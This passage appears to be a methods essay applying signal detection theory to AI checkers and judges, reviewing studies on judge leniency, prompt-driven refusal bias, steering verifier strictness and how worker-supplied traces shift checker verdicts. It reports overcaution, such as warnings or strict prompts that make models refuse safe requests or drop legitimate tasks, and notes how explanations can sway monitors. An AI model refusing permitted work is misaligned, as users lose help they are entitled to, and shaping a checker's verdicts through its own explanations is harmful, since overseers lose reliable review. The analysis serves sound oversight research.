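If a checker's ROC curve is a straight line in z-coordinates, with a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 2, then a threshold at z(F) = −1 (a false-alarm rate of 16%) gives z(H) = 1.4 and d′ = 1.4 + 1 = 2.4. Lowering the threshold to z(F) = 0 (a false-alarm rate of 50%) gives z(H) = 2 and d′ = 2.0. d′ falls even though the checker separates sound from flawed outputs exactly as well as before, because both points are on the same ROC curve. With a slope of 1.67 and the same intercept, the same shift would raise d′ from 1.33 to 2.0, and lowering the threshold would look like an improvement. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, makes the general point that when the variances are unequal, a d′ calculated at one cut-off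 isn't free of bias.

Two measures avoid the problem. For a line with intercept a and slope s,

dₐ = a × √(2 / (1 + s²))

AUC = Φ(a / √(1 + s²))

dₐ is the distance between the means divided by an average of the two standard deviations. It equals d′ when the slope is 1. In the example, dₐ is 2.43 and AUC is 0.96 wherever the threshold lies.

 

Little is known about how unequal the widths are for language models, but the best evidence so far is Cacioli's registered study. Cacioli had three fairly small models answer 8,000 trivia and search questions (5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions) at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Two of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, had been trained to follow instructions, and the third, Llama-3-8B-Base, had not. The score on each trial was the average log-probability per token that the model assigned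 to its own answer, a measure of how likely the answer was under the model. Cacioli sorted these scores into 20 bins and treated each boundary between bins as a threshold.

The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. The abstract gives a range of 0.52 to 0.84, with the two instruction-trained models at the low end. For comparison, slopes in human recognition memory are typically about 0.80. Cacioli counts correct answers as the signal, so a slope below 1 means that the scores of correct answers vary more than those of wrong ones. The suggested reason is that a model has learned some correct answers very well and others barely, while its wrong answers are best guesses whose scores cluster in between. If flawed answers were the signal, as they are for a checker, the slopes would be the reciprocals of these values, about 1.2 to 1.9.

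Those figures don't transfer directly to checkers, because the models were scoring their own answers, not another model's, and all three had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The labels were also noisy. In a human spot-check of 1,200 judgments, the automatic scoring had a missed-match rate of 30.1%, mostly because it failed to recognise correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Cacioli argues that this only lowers the sensitivity estimates, but it could plausibly affect the slopes too, since it mixes correct answers into the "wrong" group. The study does show that equal widths should not be assumed.

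Cacioli had registered a prediction that temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 would shift the criterion and leave AUC unchanged (a difference of at most 0.016). AUC instead rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures tested. For the base model on TriviaQA, AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 and the criterion from −2.51 to −1.43, while the share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The model itself was the same at every temperature, but a higher temperature changes which answer it gives as well as the probability it assigns to that answer, so the answers being scored were different. A checker reads a fixed output, so temperature might affect it differently, though it could still change any reasoning the checker writes before its verdict.

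### Comparing whole curves with graded scores

A single accept-or-reject verdict per output gives one point on the ROC curve, and one point can't reveal the slope. The experimenter could get more points by running the test again under stricter or more lenient instructions, but it is cheaper to ask for a graded score. Suppose a checker rates 100 sound and 100 flawed outputs from 1 (surely sound) to 5 (surely flawed), with these invented results:

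| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs | 50 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Flawed outputs | 7 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 60 |

Each boundary between ratings can serve as a threshold. Counting only a 5 as a rejection gives one pair of H and F, counting 4 and 5 gives another, and so on:

| Counts as a rejection | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.81 | 0.65 |
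| 4 or 5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.70 | 0.14 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 1.60 | −0.28 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.48 | −0.74 |

All four rows come from the same 200 ratings, yet d′ falls steadily from 1.81 to 1.48 as the threshold drops. A line through the four points on a z-ROC plot has a slope of 0.79 and an intercept of 1.48, which gives an AUC of 0.88. This line is good enough for a quick look at the data, but Landy recommends maximum likelihood for a proper fit, because H and F both contain sampling error and ordinary regression assumes that only one of them does. Joining the ROC points with straight lines gives a slightly smaller area of 0.86, because the lines run below the curve.

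To test an instruction, the experimenter collects ratings on the same outputs with and without it and plots both sets of points. If they lie along one curve, the instruction moved only the threshold. If one set lies above the other, the instruction changed discriminability. AUC depends only on the order of the outputs by rating, so it stays the same if the checker, for example, gives every output one point more in one condition. Kornbrot compared several measures using data from four people who judged the lengths of lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 100, and the measures based on area were the most consistent.

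Kornbrot's format would also suit a checker. Each person gave a verdict and a confidence, which the analysis combined on a single scale from −100 (very sure of one answer) to +100 (very sure of the other). If a checker returns REJECT or ACCEPT with a confidence, the verdict can be used to calculate d′ and c, and the combined score can be used to plot the curve. Graded scores also help when a checker rejects all the flawed outputs, because it may still be much surer about some than others. Hautus recommends ratings partly because they reduce the need for corrections. If no outputs receive a particular rating, the experimenter can merge it with a neighbouring one.

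All this fails if the checker uses only a few of the available numbers. If it states a confidence of 95 with every verdict, its scores take just two values, and the plot has a single point between the corners. The area under the two straight lines through that point is (1 + J)/2, which equals the accuracy on an evenly split test. For the checker with d′ = 2, this area would be 0.84 at c = 0 and 0.74 at c = −1, although the true AUC is 0.92 at both. So an AUC calculated from such scores depends on the threshold as much as J does. Estimating a slope takes at least two well-separated points, and checking whether the line is straight takes at least three.

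Cacioli's results for Mistral were affected by sparse scores. At low temperatures most of the model's scores fell into a few of the 20 bins, and at a temperature of 0.1 the 95% interval for dₐ ran from 1.51 to 4.55. Rebinning the scores so that each bin held the same number changed Mistral's dₐ by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.06 or less for the two Llama models. This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that Mistral discriminates better than Llama-3-Instruct. Cacioli bases the claim on their dₐ at a temperature of 1.0, which is 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama-3-Instruct. But Mistral's AUC is lower, at 0.713 compared with 0.773, and Cacioli describes AUC as the measure that held up under both ways of binning.

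When stated confidence is too coarse, the experimenter can use the probability that the model assigns to REJECT rather than ACCEPT, if the software provides it, or run the checker many times and use the share of rejections. The average log-probability of the whole output is less suitable. Cacioli found that models gave reference answers no higher probability than their own mistakes (dₐ close to 0), but far higher probability than random wrong answers (dₐ from 1.7 to 3.4). The score reflects how natural a text is as well as whether it is correct, and language models' errors tend to sound natural.

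### Testing whether a condition changed d′ or c

With several conditions, checkers and repeated items, calculating d′ separately for each cell becomes awkward, and a regression can do the whole job at once. Vuorre, in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, shows that the equal-width model is a probit regression, an ordinary type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes that works in units of z. For a test with two conditions, it reads:

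z(probability of rejection) = b₀ + b₁ × flaw + b₂ × condition + b₃ × flaw × condition

Here *flaw* is 1 for a flawed output and 0 for a sound one, and *condition* is 1 with the new instruction and 0 without it. Filling in the zeros and ones gives z(F) and z(H) for each condition:

| | z(F) | z(H) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | b₀ | b₀ + b₁ | b₁ |
| With the instruction | b₀ + b₂ | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ | b₁ + b₃ |

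The interaction b₃ is therefore the change in d′. The criterion c is minus half the sum of z(H) and z(F), so its change is −½(2b₂ + b₃), or −(b₂ + ½b₃). It is easy to mistake −b₂ for the change in c, but the two are equal only when b₃ is 0 or *flaw* is coded as −½ and +½. Vuorre uses the −½ and +½ coding, which makes the intercept −c and removes the need to add ½b₃.

Suppose an instruction raises Checker A's hit rate from 80% to 90% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 35%. The regression gives b₂ = 0.46 and b₃ = −0.02, so d′ barely changes, and c changes by −(0.46 − 0.01) = −0.45. The instruction halves the number of missed errors almost entirely by lowering the threshold.

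The margins of error are again wide. With 100 sound and 100 flawed outputs in each condition and independent verdicts, the change in c is −0.45 ± 0.29 and the change in d′ is −0.02 ± 0.58. The instruction clearly moved the threshold, but it could also have raised or lowered d′ by half a unit. An interaction that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that discriminability stayed the same. To show that, the experimenter needs to decide beforehand how small a change is negligible, as Cacioli did for AUC, and then collect enough outputs to rule out anything larger. Narrowing the interval for the change in d′ to ±0.2 would take about 830 outputs of each kind per condition. Using the same outputs in both conditions reduces that number, provided the analysis accounts for the pairing.

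A multilevel version of the regression, which Vuorre also describes, lets items and checkers differ. It estimates each checker's d′ and c along with the group's average, and it draws on the other checkers' results to keep the estimates finite for a checker with no false alarms. It also avoids the error of pooling verdicts from checkers with different thresholds, which can make the group's d′ lower than any member's. For example, if two checkers both have d′ = 2, but one has c = 1 and the other has c = −1, their average hit rate is 74% and their average false-alarm rate is 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28.

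The regression also assumes equal widths. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.6, lowering the threshold reduced d′ by 0.4 without changing the ROC curve, and this reduction would appear in the regression as an interaction of −0.4. When an instruction changes c a lot and d′ a little, one needs graded scores to tell whether discriminability has really changed.

A regression on the false alarms alone can't separate discriminability from bias at all, however many sound outputs it includes. The equal-width model gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c, so a rise in F may come from a lower d′, a lower c or both. It is one equation with two unknowns, and the hit rate has to supply the other equation. If F rises from 20% to 35%, each of these explanations fits equally well:

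| Hit rate | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 80% to 90.3% | 0 | −0.46 |
| Stays at 80% | −0.46 | −0.23 |
| Falls from 80% to 65% | −0.91 | 0 |

In the first row, the checker has become more biased toward rejecting outputs, while in the third it has become worse at telling sound outputs from flawed ones, with no change in bias. The verdicts on sound outputs look the same in both rows. Reporting the effect as an odds ratio or adding more predictors to the regression doesn't change that.

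## How strict checkers are, and how instructions change it

### Fourteen lenient checkers

A checker has a bias towards accepting or rejecting even before anyone varies its instructions. Jain and colleagues measured this bias in 14 models that judged feedback on students' Python programs. The same 14 models had written the feedback, which covered 366 faulty programs from 69 assignments. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, judging 5,520 items valid and 453 invalid.

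As the first section mentioned, H was typically below 25% and F mostly below 4%. Treating these limits as the rates of a single checker gives

d′ = z(0.25) − z(0.04) = −0.67 + 1.75 = 1.08

c = −½(−0.67 − 1.75) = 1.21

These figures are rough because they come from limits, not from any one checker's results. They suggest that a checker like this can tell valid from invalid feedback to some extent, but needs a lot of evidence before it rejects anything. With the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint, it would catch about 71% of the invalid feedback and wrongly reject 29% of the valid feedback.

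Gemini 2.5-Pro looked like an exception. It had the highest rates of any model both for catching invalid feedback (53.5%) and for wrongly rejecting valid feedback (16.2%), which give a d′ of 1.07 and a c of 0.45. It caught more than twice as much invalid feedback as the lenient checker above, with almost the same discriminability.

Other checkers lean the opposite way. The error rates of Mahmud's circuit checkers on natural bugs give a c of about −0.4, and Chen and colleagues' checkers missed hardly any errors. Prompt wording may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues tell the checker that the assistant is sometimes wrong. Jain and colleagues also warn that feedback may be invalid, but they attribute the feedback to a teaching assistant, and their worked example opens with an item judged valid. The tasks, errors and models differ too, so these studies can't show how much of the contrast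 comes from the wording.

### Voting as a threshold

When 14 checkers judge the same item, the number that reject it serves as a suspicion score, and the voting rule sets the threshold. A majority rule, which accepts an item if at least 8 of the 14 call it valid, caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues proposed a "minority veto" instead, which rejects an item if at least 4 checkers reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, so d′ is about 1.2 and c is about 1.1. Even with the veto, the group was nearly as lenient as the typical single checker.

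A lower threshold would catch more errors, but more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 checkers, so no voting rule can catch those. A veto by a single checker would catch most of the others but could wrongly reject up to 42% of the valid feedback.

The veto was meant to estimate what share of each worker model's feedback was valid. Its largest error on the six labelled models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single checker. The majority rule's largest error was initially 14.8 points, because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable and the rule in effect counted them as votes to reject. Repairing most of these verdicts reduced its largest error to 4.8 points.

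The veto can estimate the valid share accurately and still detect errors poorly. If 75 of 1,000 items are invalid, roughly the share in this dataset, the veto wrongly rejects about 42 valid items and wrongly accepts about 52 invalid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel, so it accepts about 935 items when 925 are valid. If 300 were invalid, it would accept about 876 at the same error rates, when only 700 were valid.

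Jain and colleagues also tried a regression that treats each worker model's valid share and each checker's two error rates as unknowns. It has 42 unknowns and 196 observations, one for each pairing of a worker model with a checker, and uses human labels for a few worker models to constrain the solution. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one worker model, the regression did as well as the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its largest error fell to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a checker has the same H and F for every worker model, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. It corrects the reported pass rate but doesn't change individual verdicts, so the student still receives the bad feedback.

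### What a judge prefers when there is no difference

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read two answers and either name the better one or declare a tie. They call a preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

Models rarely preferred one of two identical answers when the answers contained ordinary text. Three models declared a tie on all 40 of these trials. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, still preferred one of two blank answers on all 80 blank trials. Pooling the blank and ordinary trials would have given it a false-preference rate of 67%.

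Answers that differed in wording but met the same items on a checklist caused more trouble. Usami and colleagues showed each of 60 such pairs in both orders, to see whether a model was following the content or the position:

| Model | Verdicts that named a winner | Pairs where it chose the same answer twice | Pairs where it chose the same position twice | Pairs where it chose in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
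| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 27 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0 | 5 | 21 |

Llama-3.1-8B almost always chose by position. Qwen2.5-14B stuck with the same answer in 27 pairs, which may reflect real differences that the checklist didn't cover.

A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from naming a winner between equal answers. When the answers differed by one requirement, the stricter prompt also cut how often the model picked the better one from 94% to 50%, and the model called ties instead. This looks like a higher threshold for declaring a winner, but Usami and colleagues say their data can't establish that the model's ability to tell the answers apart stayed the same.

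Their larger experiment allows a rough check. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels some answers as better than others, and paired each preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length. The neutral prompt and the strict prompt each produced 204 verdicts per model. Suppose the judge compares the two answers and names a winner only if one leads by more than t. If μ is the average lead of the better answer, the earlier formulas for H and F apply with "correct choice" and "wrong choice" in their place:

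μ = ½[z(correct) − z(wrong)]

t = −½[z(correct) + z(wrong)]

So μ corresponds to d′/2 and t corresponds to c.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | μ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict (one reply unreadable) | 120 | 67 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

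For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt moved the threshold by about 0.6. The drop in μ is well within its margin of error, which is roughly 0.3 even if the verdicts are independent. With the strict prompt, the model made 48 fewer correct choices and 19 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong choice is than a tie.

The single threshold is a simplification, though. Success fell from 87% to 46% in one presentation order, but only from 78% to 72% in the other. On Qwen3.6-35B, wrong choices rose slightly along with ties. A higher threshold alone would not increase wrong choices, but the rise is small enough to be chance. The strict prompt had almost no effect on two other models, gpt-oss-120b and one served as qwen3.8-flash-next.

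How much a strict prompt lowers accuracy can also depend on the kind of task. On another 485 questions, Qwen3.5-35B picked the preferred answer 86% of the time with the neutral prompt and 80% with the strict one. On the questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, that rate fell from 59% to 38%.

### Telling a model to refuse more

The most systematic test of instructions concerns a related decision, whether to refuse a user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts (*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, 2026). System prompts are standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. In this test, a hit is a refused unsafe request and a false alarm is a refused safe one.

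The prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might contain only an instruction to put safety first. An explicit one described what to refuse, and the clearest also gave a default action for uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models judged 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

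Gupta and Tanwisuth report each factor's influence as a partial η², which is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Factor | Partial η² for c | Partial η² for d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on both response bias (c) and discriminability (d′). The prompt family affected c much more than d′. Average c fell from 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. At the average d′ of about 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

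Average d′, which is z(H) − z(F), ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 across the families whose averages Gupta and Tanwisuth report. That spread of 0.21 is less than half the spread in c when both are put on a common scale. The formula for c halves the sum z(H) + z(F), so a spread of 0.25 in c corresponds to a change of 0.50 in the sum. The changes in d′ also went in different directions in different models.

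Clearer, more detailed prompts made models readier to refuse, with the criterion c falling from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 across the three levels. They didn't make models reliably better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, as average d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

The measurements have some weaknesses. Because of cost, the three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) saw only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual d′ values mean little. The main pattern held without these models, and also when all 13 models were compared on the same 28 requests. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models. The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even if the model asked it because it had noticed the danger. This may partly explain why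 prompts that encouraged such questions had a fairly low d′.

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured refusal of requests, not review of outputs, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that telling a checker to be strict will mostly move its threshold. An instruction can also give the checker information, such as a requirement it didn't know about or a common type of bug, which could raise d′ in a way that a general call for caution can't.

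### Telling a model how common errors are

Someone who knows roughly what share of outputs is flawed might put the figure in the prompt. *Represented but misread*, which had models judge whether German texts were written by AI, compared the effect of such a statement with what probability theory requires. An ideal judge multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence in the text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. The judge's log odds that a text is AI-written should therefore rise by the same amount for every text, ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

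Models fresh from pretraining moved by less than this, while most versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants moved by more. If checkers behave similarly, telling one that 10% of outputs are flawed will not set its threshold at the level that figure implies, so the experimenter has to measure the threshold.

Even the order of the two possible answers can change a model's judgments. OLMo 2, before any assistant training, called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none with the order reversed. A checker's prompt that offers "ACCEPT or REJECT" is therefore worth testing with the words swapped.

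A strong bias toward one answer can hide a fair amount of ability to tell messages apart. In pilot work for the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI under any of five prompts. Its confidence ratings still had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, so it often ranked the messages correctly even though it labeled most of them human.

Labelled examples had a different effect from stated base rates. Unlike a base rate, examples can show a model which features go with which label. With 16 correctly labelled texts in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, but two examples hardly helped. Many of the models started near or below chance, so they had a lot to learn from examples. A checker that already recognises most errors may gain less.

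### Warnings that changed more than the threshold

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the credibility of 250 genuine items and 250 model-written ones on a seven-point scale, with different texts added beforehand. The aim was to make the models more resistant to misinformation. Human annotators checked 150 of the model-written items and found none verifiably false, so the AUC measures how well the ratings separate genuine items from model-written ones, rather than true items from false ones.

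In the table, a negative change in c means more readiness to distrust, as elsewhere in this text. (Kanaan and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

| Text added | Gemma-2-27B: AUC | Change in c | Llama-3.1-8B: AUC | Change in c | GPT-OSS-20B: AUC | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.755 | | 0.672 | | 0.726 | |
| Short warning | 0.816 | −0.09 | 0.713 | −0.14 | 0.750 | −0.35 |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 | −0.14 | 0.671 | −0.28 | 0.710 | −0.37 |
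| Instruction to be sceptical | 0.789 | 0.00 | 0.672 | +0.04 | 0.821 | −1.36 |
| Fact-checked false claims | 0.827 | +0.02 | 0.675 | +0.28 | 0.707 | −0.04 |
| Model-written examples | 0.683 | −0.12 | 0.674 | −0.31 | 0.759 | −0.38 |

An unrelated message made Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B about as distrustful as the model-written examples did. Without this control, an experimenter could easily have attributed the distrust to the content of the examples.

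Some additions changed the AUC. On Gemma-2-27B, the short warning raised it by 0.06 and the fact-checked claims by 0.07, while the unrelated message and the model-written examples each lowered it by about as much. On GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction to be sceptical raised it by 0.09. With 250 items of each kind, the difference between two such AUCs has a margin of error of about 0.06 if the ratings are independent, so chance might explain the smaller changes.

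The rise on GPT-OSS-20B could also come from a wider spread of ratings rather than better judgment. Without added instructions, the model's ratings averaged 6.4 for the genuine items and 5.8 for the model-written ones, close to the top of a seven-point scale. The sceptical instruction lowered these averages to 5.8 and 4.5. If many ratings had been stuck at 6 or 7, spreading them out could reveal differences that the model could already detect.

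Kanaan and colleagues also tested whether better ratings led to better decisions. Models rated 196 false notices and 196 genuine counterparts, and then a user asked them to act on each one, for example by making a payment. Across five models, a short warning and two longer messages with examples all raised the AUC of the ratings, by 0.02 to 0.20. If failing to act counts as a rejection, the published action rates also give d′ and c for the decisions:

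| Model | H, without → with warning | F, without → with warning | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 → 0.47 | 0.04 → 0.22 | 1.08 → 0.70 | 1.21 → 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.01 → 0.08 | 1.74 → 1.35 | 1.45 → 0.73 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 0.71 → 0.93 | 0.11 → 0.52 | 1.78 → 1.43 | 0.34 → −0.76 |

In these three models, the warning raised the threshold for acting by 0.7 to 1.1 but did not raise d′, and any fall in d′ was smaller than its margin of error. With the warning, the share of false notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate tasks it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%. The warning improved the ordering of the ratings but mostly made the decisions more cautious. This is a reason to calculate discriminability for both the score and the verdict when a checker writes one and then the other.

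Asking for a credibility rating seems to have improved the model's ability to tell scams and false claims from legitimate tasks, not just moved its threshold for acting. On 204 real scams and false claims, Llama-3.1-8B failed to act on 22.5% when it had to rate them first and on 7.8% when it didn't. It completed 97.5% of the legitimate tasks either way, so d′ was 1.20 with the rating and 0.54 without it. These results come from a single run with very few false alarms, and the difference only just exceeds its margin of error.

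### Changing strictness inside the model

Developers with access to a model's internal states can change its strictness without rewriting the prompt. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) does this with models that check solutions to math problems step by step. The method adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state at the tokens that separate the steps. One vector makes the checker stricter and another more lenient.

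When the researchers applied the vectors to every solution, the strict one made the checker reject more of the flawed solutions but accept fewer of the sound ones, and the lenient one did the reverse. A moving threshold would produce these trade-offs, but they don't by themselves show that d′ stayed constant.

The paper's own method, VerifySteer, therefore chooses whether to steer the model toward more or less strictness for each solution, based on the model's internal state after the problem and proposed solution. It then intervenes only at tokens where the model's state there is far enough out of line with the chosen direction.

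Choosing strictness case by case can raise d′ as well as move c. If the checker's internal state contains evidence of an error that would not otherwise affect its verdict, being stricter on those solutions raises H without raising F as much. If the choice is unrelated to whether a solution is flawed, the varying threshold only adds noise and lowers d′ measured over all the solutions.

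## Explanations and documentation supplied with the output

Worker models often explain or document their output. A coding model may add comments and describe its change, a model that answers questions may show its reasoning, and an agent may list the steps it took. The checker reads this text along with the output, so the text can change the verdict even when the output stays the same.

An explanation might reassure the checker, which then treats the work as already checked and lets errors through. This would lower both the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, and so raise c. An explanation might instead give the checker more to doubt, because every added claim is something it may fail to confirm. In that case both rates would rise and c would fall. An explanation could also change d′, either by helping the checker find errors and confirm sound work or by making errors harder to see.

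### Human reviewers

Most of the evidence that explanations reassure a checker comes from studies of people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in which 1,626 participants, advised by an AI system, judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right about as often as an unaided person, 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, so always following it was not the best strategy. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

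Explanations didn't improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, it was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with highlighted words. But on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because a review has only two possible labels, a person's wrong answer is a false alarm if the AI was right and a missed error if it was wrong. So F and H both fell on the beer reviews, as they would if people needed more evidence before they overruled the AI.

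The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong, people shown the explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and may have learned to rely on it less.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the effort of checking an AI's suggestion affects whether people accept it when it is wrong. In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested one. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The studies measured "overreliance", the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is the miss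 rate, 1 − H.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. Following a highlighted path until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. When the explanation listed the directions in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace the route themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who got no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

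A lower miss rate could mean that reviewers are better at detecting errors or just more suspicious. But in the largest mazes, the highlighted path also raised overall accuracy, which suggests that people got better at finding the AI's errors. An explanation can therefore help a reviewer if it makes errors easier to find, which a claim that the answer is right doesn't do.

### Procedural traces

Chen and colleagues tested the two predictions on language models. They call an account of the worker model's claimed steps a procedural trace, and note that it may not match what the model actually did. Their checkers were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B. Each checker judged a sound and a flawed version of each of the 19 restaurant recommendations. It judged each version three times at each of four levels of trace, both with and without evidence labels. Of the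 4,560 judgments, 4,551 were readable.

In the Nashville task from the first section, the flawed version recommends Chateau West, which breaks the budget criterion, and comes with one of these traces:

| Trace level | What the checker reads |
|---|---|
| None | Only the recommendation |
| Concise | Four steps, ending with "Selected Chateau West as the best overall match" |
| Detailed | Seven steps, with one for each criterion, such as "Assessment: satisfies 'budget'" |
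| Flawed verification | Eight steps, including a claim to have "specifically re-examined the budget evidence" and confirmed that the restaurant meets the criterion |

The sound version uses the same templates with Le Sel in place of Chateau West.

The evidence labels changed only the tags on the customer reviews. Without labels, the complaint about an $80 meal had the tag "feature: price, sentiment: neg". With labels, the tag also identified the restaurant, with "about: Chateau West".

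The checkers did not become gullible. As noted earlier, they caught 99.3% of the errors without a trace and 100% with the longest one. In 98.1% of these hits, the stated reason also named the criterion that the restaurant broke. But three of the five checkers wrongly rejected many more sound recommendations when a trace was attached:

| Checker | F without labels: no trace → longest trace | F with labels: no trace → longest trace |
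|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | Little change |

Across all five checkers, each step up in trace level multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 1.44 (95% interval 1.28 to 1.63), while evidence labels multiplied them by 0.34 (0.17 to 0.67). The rise with trace level was steepest for Qwen3-Next, whose odds were multiplied by about 3.4 per level without labels and 2.0 with them. For the two Claude models, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

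Labels made false alarms rarer at every level, but longer traces still increased them. For Gemma and MiniMax, the odds of a false alarm rose at least as steeply with labels as without. So the missing labels can't fully explain why longer traces led to more rejections.

### Did d′ really stay the same?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces moved the threshold but did not change the ability to detect errors. Their pooled results without labels seem to support this. In the table below, the hit counts are calculated from the published rates, and the other columns are as published.

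| Trace level | Hits out of about 285 | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 281 | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 282 | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 285 | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Flawed verification | 285 | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

False alarms rose by 21 percentage points, which would have lowered d′ from 2.42 to 1.90 if hits had stayed at 281 out of 285. Four more hits kept d′ from falling, because a perfect 285 raised z(H) from 2.15 to 2.92 under the log-linear correction. The conclusion that discriminability held therefore depends on four judgments and on the value that the correction assigns to a perfect score.

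The pooled figures also hide opposite results for individual checkers. Chen and colleagues published c for Qwen3-Next and Gemma in the condition without labels. Together, c and F determine how many of the 57 flawed recommendations each checker rejected, and the same formula then gives d′. With labels, the published rates imply that every checker caught every error, both without a trace and with the longest trace. The d′ values in this table are calculated from the published rates, and the study does not report them.

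| Checker | Hits: no trace → longest trace | d′: no trace → longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, no labels | 57 → 57 | 2.2 → 0.7 |
| Gemma, no labels | 54 → 57 | 1.9 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-Next, labels | 57 → 57 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
| Gemma, labels | 57 → 57 | 3.9 → 2.9 |

Taken at face value, the first row means that Qwen3-Next lost most of its ability to tell sound recommendations from flawed ones. Gemma seems to have improved slightly without labels, but only because it missed three errors when given no trace and none when given the longest one. In the other three rows, the checker already caught every error, so its hit rate could not rise and every extra false alarm lowered the calculated d′.

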